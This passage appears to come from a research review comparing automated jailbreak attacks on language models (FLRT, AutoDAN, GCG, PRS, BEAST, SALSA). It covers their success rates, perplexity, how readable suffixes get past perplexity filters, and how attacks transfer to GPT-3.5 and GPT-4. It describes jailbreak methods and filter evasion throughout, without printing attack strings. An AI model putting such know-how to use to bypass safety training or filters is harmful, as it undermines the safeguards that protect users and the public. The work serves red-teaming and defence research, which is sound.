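The request counts were calculated from the percentages. With 520 requests per model, the margin of error from the choice of requests is small, about two percentage points either way for Llama-2. Each attack took 15 minutes on an H100 graphics processor, or 10 minutes for the smaller Phi-3, so all 520 attacks on Llama-2 would take about 130 hours on one processor. Thompson and Sklar put the cost of a single attack at under a dollar. They say that an attack normally succeeds long before the run ends, and that the remaining iterations mostly make the text more fluent.

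The low perplexities don't show that the prompts are readable. In these runs, Thompson and Sklar left out the repetition penalty and didn't average perplexity over several models, and they acknowledge that the prompts often repeat tokens. The single-request results don't include a run with both. Adding them would probably reduce the success rate or raise the perplexity, since the search would have fewer ways to satisfy the fluency term.

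Phi-3's perplexity of 287 is almost nine times as high as Llama-2's, likely because the search had to use less predictable text to succeed on Phi-3. Differences in how the two models score the same text are probably not the main reason, since Phi-3 and Llama-2 assigned perplexities of 123 and 124 to a universal prompt that Thompson and Sklar optimized for several models.

FLRT's success rate on Vicuna-7B is 99.4%. The most comparable figure for AutoDAN is 100%, on the single requests it was optimized for. Both attacks almost always work on that model, so results on it can't establish which is stronger. Thompson and Sklar recommend testing on models with stronger safety training for this reason. Llama-2 is the only such model for which both attacks' original papers report results.

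### Comparing results from different papers

Thompson and Sklar compare FLRT with six other attacks on Llama-2-7B. One of them, ASETF, turns GCG's suffixes into fluent text after the search.

| Attack | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| FLRT | 96% | 33 |
| COLD-Attack | 67% | 27 |
| GCG | 56% | over 100,000 |
| ASETF | 37% | 33 |
| AutoDAN | 31% | 769 |
| AdvPrompter | 23% | 87 |
| BEAST | 12% | "low" |

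The table looks like the result of one experiment, but several of the figures match results that other researchers obtained under different conditions.

AutoDAN's entry matches the small Llama-2 test at w₂ = 150, where Zhu and colleagues reported a training success rate of 30.8% and a perplexity of 769.3. This training rate can fairly be compared with FLRT's single-request rate, since each attack was tested on the request it was optimized for. But the AutoDAN figure seems to come from only 13 runs, four of which succeeded, so its 95% confidence interval extends from about 13% to 58%. FLRT's rate is well above that range, though the size of its lead is very uncertain.

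The perplexities in the two rows measure different things. Zhu and colleagues measured only the suffix, while Thompson and Sklar measured the whole message. Suppose that a harmless ten-token request has a perplexity of 50 and is followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 769. The perplexity of the whole message is then

exp( (10 × log 50 + 20 × log 769) / 30 ) ≈ 309

So part of the gap between 769 and 33 could come from which text was measured. Including the same request could also raise the perplexity, for example from 12 for the suffix alone to about 19. The measuring models differ too, since FLRT used the model under attack to measure perplexity. Thompson and Sklar recommend measuring the whole prompt because the request and the attack text have to fit together. That is a sensible standard for new experiments, but it doesn't make the older figures comparable.

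BEAST's 12% matches the result Sadasivan and colleagues got with a limit of two minutes per request, while FLRT ran for 15 minutes on a faster processor. GCG's 56% matches the rate Zou and colleagues reported for 100 requests, each with its own suffix. According to Zhu and colleagues, those experiments used Llama-2's original system prompt, which its developers later dropped as the default. That prompt contains safety instructions and makes the model harder to attack. The Llama-2 attacks printed in the FLRT paper don't include it.

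AutoDAN's position in the table depends on which source is used. Guo and colleagues measured 68% with GPT-4 as the judge, which would put AutoDAN level with COLD-Attack instead of far behind it. The AdvPrefix experiments gave 26% with the usual target response. Results for the same attack on the same model therefore range from 26% to 68%, depending on who ran it and how.

FLRT may still be the strongest of these attacks on Llama-2, since its success rate is far above the others in the table. But the gap is smaller under a more lenient judge. When Guo and colleagues searched for refusal phrases instead of asking GPT-4, both AutoDAN and COLD-Attack reached 92%. Measuring FLRT's lead would require running all the attacks on the same requests, with the same system prompt, computing budget and judge.

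### Tests under common conditions

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* makes a comparison of this kind but includes neither of the two attacks. Its "AutoDan" is the genetic algorithm of Liu and colleagues, and it leaves out FLRT. The most similar attack it tests is BEAST, which also generates text from left to right.

The researchers wanted a measure of readability that didn't depend on any one language model, so they counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of text. In their model, the probability of a token given the previous one is

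p(token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token

The filter adds one to the count of every token pair so that unseen pairs don't have zero probability. It computes the perplexity of each stretch of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any stretch reaches 38,276, a threshold chosen to let 99.9% of ordinary text pass. The counts use Llama-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so this lenient threshold is higher than the perplexity of uniform guessing, and a prompt can pass without making sense.

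They also adapted each attack to the filter, which for GCG meant considering only replacements that would pass. They ran the attacks on 300 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, gave every target model Llama-2's safety-oriented system prompt, and judged all the responses with the same version of Llama-2-13B, trained for the purpose. PRS, the most successful attack, makes random token replacements in a suffix and places the request inside a fixed template.

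| Attack | Average of ten models, original | Average of ten models, adapted to filter | Llama-2-7B, original | Llama-2-7B, adapted to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% | 82% | 63% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues' genetic algorithm | 22% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The original versions of GCG and PRS almost never got past the filter, so their figures in the "original" columns were measured without it. The adapted versions of both had higher average success rates than the three attacks designed to write fluent text. The filter had little or no effect on those three attacks, but their success rates were low even without it.

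This is consistent with the failure of GCG-reg because the two versions of GCG handle perplexity differently. GCG-reg penalizes every increase in perplexity, even when the suffix is already readable enough to pass. The adapted GCG can use any text below its perplexity limit without a penalty. That limit is also much looser than Zhu and colleagues' filter, flagging 0.1% of ordinary prompts rather than 10%.

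PRS was much less successful when the researchers tightened the filter so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, struggling to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Readable text therefore helps an attacker most when the defender is willing to reject a noticeable share of legitimate prompts.

They also tried PRS against a filter that used Llama-2's own perplexity. On 50 requests, PRS's success rate fell from 90% to 62%, the same as with the token-pair filter, but finding a working prompt took about 4.5 times as much computation as with that filter. This weakens Jain and colleagues' early evidence that perplexity filters are hard to evade, but it doesn't show how AutoDAN or FLRT would rank under the same conditions. BEAST's poor result is a reason for caution about readable attacks, though it may not apply to FLRT, whose search can revise its text and whose loss covers more of the reply.

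Gemma-7B was the model most resistant to PRS. The attack quickly made the target token likely, but the model often refused immediately afterwards. Thompson and Sklar introduced FLRT's teacher model to prevent this kind of reversal.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that fine-tunes a model to misdirect searches for adversarial suffixes. They first measured several attacks without any defence and with an ordinary perplexity filter, on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The AutoDAN they tested is again the genetic algorithm.

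| Victim | GCG, no filter | GCG, with filter | Genetic algorithm, no filter | Genetic algorithm, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28% | 4% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 3% | 29% | 29% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 9% | 49% | 49% |

As in Zhu and colleagues' test, the filter stops most of GCG's attacks and none of the readable ones. But the readable prompts here are variations on jailbreaks that people wrote, so the result supports using readable text in general but isn't evidence for AutoDAN's way of producing it.

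Two of the victim models also appear in the N-gram experiments, so their results can be compared between papers. The rates for GCG without a filter are almost identical, at 9% and 7% on Llama-3-8B and 70% and 71% on Vicuna-13B. The rates for the genetic algorithm differ widely. The N-gram researchers measured 4% on Llama-3-8B, where Du and colleagues measured 29%, and 67% on Vicuna-13B, where Du and colleagues measured 49%. Because the N-gram rate is lower on one model and higher on the other, no single correction for a stricter judge or harder requests would reconcile the results. The comparison between AutoDAN and FLRT has the same problem.

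Neither paper gives results for Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN or for FLRT on newer models. The published success rates for these two attacks are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are best treated as historical. The rates would not necessarily be lower on later models, because a newer model can be more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. In the N-gram experiments, the adapted PRS succeeded on 63% of requests against Llama-2-7B, 80% against Llama-3-8B and 96% against Llama-3.1-8B. Over the same three models, the adapted GCG's success rate fell from 24% to 8% and then 7%.

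*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* reports the highest success rate of the recent gradient-based methods, 100% on 40 open models from 12 families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In each round, the attack chooses a new target response from the target model's replies. It needed about 14 rounds of ten iterations on average, and its suffixes averaged seven tokens. On four of the models, the researchers compared it with GCG, COLD-Attack, AdvPrefix and an improved version of GCG. The best of these averaged 53.2%. They did not include AutoDAN or FLRT.

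The perfect score depends on an unusual judging method. The researchers rate each reply for harmfulness, relevance, specificity, coherence and the absence of a refusal, and count it as a success if the combined score is at least 0.6. The attack chooses its targets using nearly the same criteria, so it could learn to produce replies that score well but aren't useful to an attacker. The researchers scored the other attacks the same way, but those attacks didn't use that scorer to choose their targets. Measuring how much of the lead comes from the attack itself would require an independent judge.

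## Carrying over to new requests and other models

An attacker may want to reuse a finished suffix on a request it wasn't optimized for, or on a model whose weights are secret. Readability seems to help with new requests when the suffix was optimized on only one request, though the clearest evidence comes from a single model. Results on other models are mixed. AutoDAN's suffixes carried over from Vicuna-7B to GPT-3.5 far better than GCG's did, but FLRT's universal prompt almost never worked on Llama-3-8B, and newer attacks with unreadable suffixes also succeed on GPT-3.5.

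### Training on a single request

In one set of runs, Zhu and colleagues optimized each suffix on one AdvBench request and then tried it on 25 others. The table shows the three attacks' success rates on the new requests with no filter applied.

| Victim model | No suffix | GCG | GCG-reg | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 44.0% | 34.4% | 77.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 28.0% | 57.6% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
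| Pythia-12B | 84.0% | 88.7% | 58.0% | 82.0% |

AutoDAN has a clear lead only on Vicuna-7B. On Guanaco-7B it is level with GCG-reg, and on Pythia-12B GCG does better. Pythia-12B is again a poor test because it answers most requests even without a suffix. GCG-reg's suffixes lowered that rate from 84% to 58%, so adding a suffix can make a model less likely to answer. A perplexity filter left AutoDAN's rates unchanged and reduced GCG's to zero on all three models.

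These averages come from about five runs each, with no measure of spread. AutoDAN also did better on new requests in the Llama-2 test, where the standard deviation of success between runs was 16 points for AutoDAN and 10 for GCG. If the runs on Vicuna-7B varied as much, AutoDAN's 34-point lead over GCG is about four standard errors and very likely real. Its 12-point lead on Guanaco-7B could be due to chance.

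GCG overtakes AutoDAN when both train on more requests. With 25 requests, GCG reached 96.4% on Vicuna-7B and AutoDAN reached 88.0%. The extra requests raised GCG's score by 52 points and AutoDAN's by only 10.

A likely reason is that many arbitrary strings work on only one request. After "Write a poem about a lighthouse", GCG might produce fragments of the target response, such as "poem lighthouse", which would be useless after a request for a soup recipe. Averaging over 25 requests removes most of the gain from such fragments. The readability objective also rules out many of them, so it may have some of the same effect as a larger training set. GCG-reg doesn't fit this explanation well, because its suffixes are more readable than GCG's but did worse on new requests on two of the three models.

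Transfer also depends on the rule for choosing the final suffix, which keeps the version with the highest success rate in training. With a single training request, every version that works ties at 100%, so the rule can't distinguish the more general ones.

Unreadable suffixes can generalize widely if the attacker trains on enough requests. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) optimized GCG suffixes on 25 varied AdvBench requests. They tested the suffixes on 25 new AdvBench requests and four other collections, which included hate speech and controversial topics. On the four models they discuss in most detail, the suffixes raised the success rate more on the new AdvBench requests than on the training requests. The gains were similar on three of the other collections and smaller on the fourth. Readability therefore seems to matter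 for new requests mainly when the attacker has few requests to train on.

How well a suffix works on the request it was optimized for doesn't reliably predict how well it will work on others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes suffixes that failed on their original request but succeeded on others against the same model. The study generated 100 suffixes per request from different random seeds, and the results depended on both the suffix and how vulnerable the request was.

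### FLRT's universal prompt

Thompson and Sklar optimized one prompt on ten requests against three models at once. The finished prompt has text before and after the request. GPT-4o again judged the replies.

| Victim model | Perplexity | Success on new requests | Success on training requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 106 | 90% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 124 | 90% | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini | 123 | 88% | 60% |

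On new requests, this prompt comes within six to nine points of the rates FLRT reached when it optimized a separate prompt for every request. An attacker loses little by reusing it and saves about 15 minutes of computation per request. But these figures come from a single prompt, so we can't tell from them how often a run would produce one as good.

Phi-3's lower rate in training is odd, because the optimizer worked on those ten requests. Thompson and Sklar suspect that the requests happened to be harder than average. If Phi-3's true rate were 88%, it would answer six or fewer of ten requests only about one time in 40. The other two models answered nine and ten of the same requests, so for this explanation to hold, the requests would have to be hard for Phi-3 specifically.

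Thompson and Sklar removed some parts of the prompt and tested the rest on Llama-2 to find out which parts mattered. The text before the request is a long, dreamlike prose passage, and the text after it is mostly broken formatting instructions.

| Version of the prompt | Success on new requests |
|---|---|
| Complete | 90% |
| Later part of the prose removed | 76% |
| All but the opening words of the prose removed | 54% |
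| All text before the request removed | 43% |
| All text after the request removed | 1% |

The prose achieves almost nothing without the formatting instructions, but adding it to them more than doubles their success rate. Thompson and Sklar say they are unsure what to make of the prose. Its meaning may not matter, since any long passage might distract the model in the same way. Replacing it with unrelated text of the same length would test this. The optimizer also fitted all the parts to one another, so removing one may lower the success rate partly because the others were optimized to work with it.

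### From Vicuna-7B to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Zou and colleagues optimized their suffixes on several open models to make them work on closed ones. Zhu and colleagues tested whether one open model was enough. They optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B and sent them to the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service, which had separate filters for harmful prompts and harmful replies. An attack had to pass the prompt filter, get the model to comply, and then pass the reply filter. The table gives the share of all attacks that got through each stage.

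| Stage | GCG | GCG-reg | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the prompt filter | 90.0% | 85.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-3.5 complied | 16.7% | 12.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3.5's reply passed the filter | 12.8% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4 complied | 0% | 5.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4's reply passed the filter | 0% | 5.0% | 28.9% |

The prompt filter blocked more of AutoDAN's attacks than any other method's, perhaps because harmful intent is easier to recognize in a readable message. Of the AutoDAN prompts that reached GPT-3.5, 83% succeeded, compared with 19% for GCG. The filter for harmful replies stopped few of the successful attacks. When Zhu and colleagues added a perplexity filter in front of the service, it blocked all of GCG's attacks, two thirds of GCG-reg's and none of AutoDAN's.

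All the percentages in the table are consistent with 180 attempts per method. Random variation in the sampled replies can't explain a 49-point gap over that many attempts, although the attempts probably used a small number of suffixes.

AutoDAN's rates are probably too high, because the default judge searched for refusal phrases. If the judge overstated them in the same proportion as in the hand-labelled check, AutoDAN's 66% and 29% would fall to about 51% and 13%. These rates would still be well above GCG's on both models.

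Thompson and Sklar tried FLRT's universal prompt on other models without optimizing it further. It succeeded on 69% of requests against GPT-3.5, 15% against GPT-4, 14% against GPT-4 Turbo, 12% against GPT-4o and 3% against Llama-3-8B. Their judge was stricter than a phrase search, so these rates are better compared with AutoDAN's corrected figures, which eliminate its apparent two-to-one lead on GPT-4. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so neither paper's rates are more than weak evidence about current systems.

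### Strategies that emerge without prompting

AutoDAN uses no example jailbreaks, yet many of the suffixes Zhu and colleagues show resemble tricks people use. Some move the request into another setting, such as a fictional world, a foreign language or program code. Others add detailed requirements for the answer, such as a particular format or quotations from books.

Zhu and colleagues connect these strategies to two weaknesses that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt identified in 2023. Safety training may not cover unusual settings, so a model that refuses a plain request may answer the same request inside a story. Training to follow instructions can also conflict with training to refuse, and a long list of harmless demands may make the model more likely to comply. Both weaknesses come from the usual way of training chat models, so many models should share them. A string of word fragments might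 instead depend on details specific to one model's weights. This would explain why AutoDAN's suffixes carried over to the GPT models and GCG's mostly did not.

The printed suffixes are weak evidence for this because there is no control. The readability objective favours a plausible continuation of the request, and the natural continuation of "Write a poem about a lighthouse" is a further specification, such as "in four short lines" or "in French". Vicuna-7B might therefore write many of the same phrases without the attack objective. Counting these phrases in suffixes generated with w₂ = 0 would show how much the attack objective adds. Such suffixes almost never succeeded in Zhu and colleagues' ablation, so if they contained the same strategies, the strategies alone couldn't explain AutoDAN's success.

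Unreadable suffixes can contain similar instructions. In one example from Meade and colleagues, a GCG suffix led Gemma-7B to answer one request in the style of Yoda and another in alphabetical order. The suffix was gibberish as a whole, but a few of its words named those styles. FLRT's essential formatting instructions are also far from normal writing. Thompson and Sklar think these instructions may reflect the formats that the teacher models tend to use, which would make them partly a product of FLRT's objective.

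### Whether readability explains the transfer

FLRT's universal prompt had a success rate of only 3% on Llama-3-8B, so readable text doesn't reliably carry over to other models. When FLRT optimized a separate readable prompt for each request directly on Llama-3, it succeeded on 93.5% of requests. The universal prompt must therefore rely on something that Llama-2, Phi-3 and Vicuna share but Llama-3 lacks.

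The prompt may also be less readable than its perplexity suggests. Its perplexity was 242 under Llama-3, about twice as high as under the three models that FLRT used for scoring. Llama-3's larger vocabulary probably explains some of this difference, but the search may also have exploited errors that the three scoring models share.

Meade and colleagues found inconsistent transfer in a much larger study of 13 open models. They measured how much a suffix raised the success rate above the rate for the bare request, so that requests a model would comply with anyway didn't count as successes. GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on some other models, such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On average, they had almost no effect on the six models trained with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. These were the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling models.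 Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't even carry over to Llama-2-13B-Chat.

Most of those suffixes were unreadable, so the result provides little evidence about Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN. Meade and colleagues also found inconsistent transfer with two attacks that write more readable text, BEAST and a genetic algorithm by Liu and colleagues that is also called AutoDAN. In their introduction, Meade and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues for this result, but they tested the genetic algorithm.

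This is a poor test of transfer because the readable attacks were also weak on the model they were optimized for. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST succeeded on 33% of its training requests, compared with 95% in the original paper, and the genetic algorithm reached 47% instead of 98%. Results also depended heavily on the target model, as the same genetic-algorithm prompts got past the refusal-phrase check 97% of the time on Guanaco-7B and never on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

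The success of unreadable suffixes also depends on the target model. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved GCG's search by running many short optimizations and continuing only the most promising ones. They added no readability term and optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat alone. Their suffixes succeeded on 80.5% of requests against GPT-3.5, compared with 43.3% for ordinary GCG, but on only 7.2% against Gemma-7B. The suffixes reached 93% on Mistral-7B, though these are raw success rates and may include requests that Mistral would have answered without a suffix.

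Unreadable suffixes can transfer better than GCG's 16.7% in Zhu and colleagues' test suggests. Ordinary GCG did much better on GPT-3.5 in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, although they used different requests, a different source model and another version of GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues also reproduced GCG's transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 seems to have been easy to attack with both readable and unreadable suffixes, so AutoDAN's result on GPT-4 is more useful evidence that readability helps.

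In *SALSA*, Rajput, Subramanyam and colleagues (2026) report that suffixes without readable text transferred to GPT-3.5 with a 99% success rate and to GPT-4o, a later GPT-4 model, with a 45% success rate. They trained a small generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes that had worked on three open models, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. The generator produces similar strings almost instantly, without seeing the request. It has no readability objective, and the paper's human ratings of fluency apply to the victim models' replies, not to the suffixes.

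Rajput and colleagues attribute transfer to the variety of source models, since suffixes from several families should contain patterns that work on more than one. Their explanation also relies on shared weaknesses, but it doesn't require the text to make sense. The success rate of a competing generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, rose from 1% to 22% on GPT-4o when its training suffixes came from more models. This evidence is indirect, because about three quarters of *SALSA*'s training suffixes came from a single model.

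The 45% on GPT-4o also counts a request as answered if any of 100 suffixes works. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, *SALSA* reached 96% with 100 suffixes but 5% with one. If every suffix had an independent 5% chance on every request, 100 tries would succeed 99% of the time, so the high rate may come mostly from the number of attempts. By the same calculation, a 0.6% chance per suffix would produce the 45% on GPT-4o, although the true average could be higher if some requests are much easier than others. FLRT's universal prompt succeeded on 12% of requests against GPT-4o with one attempt each.
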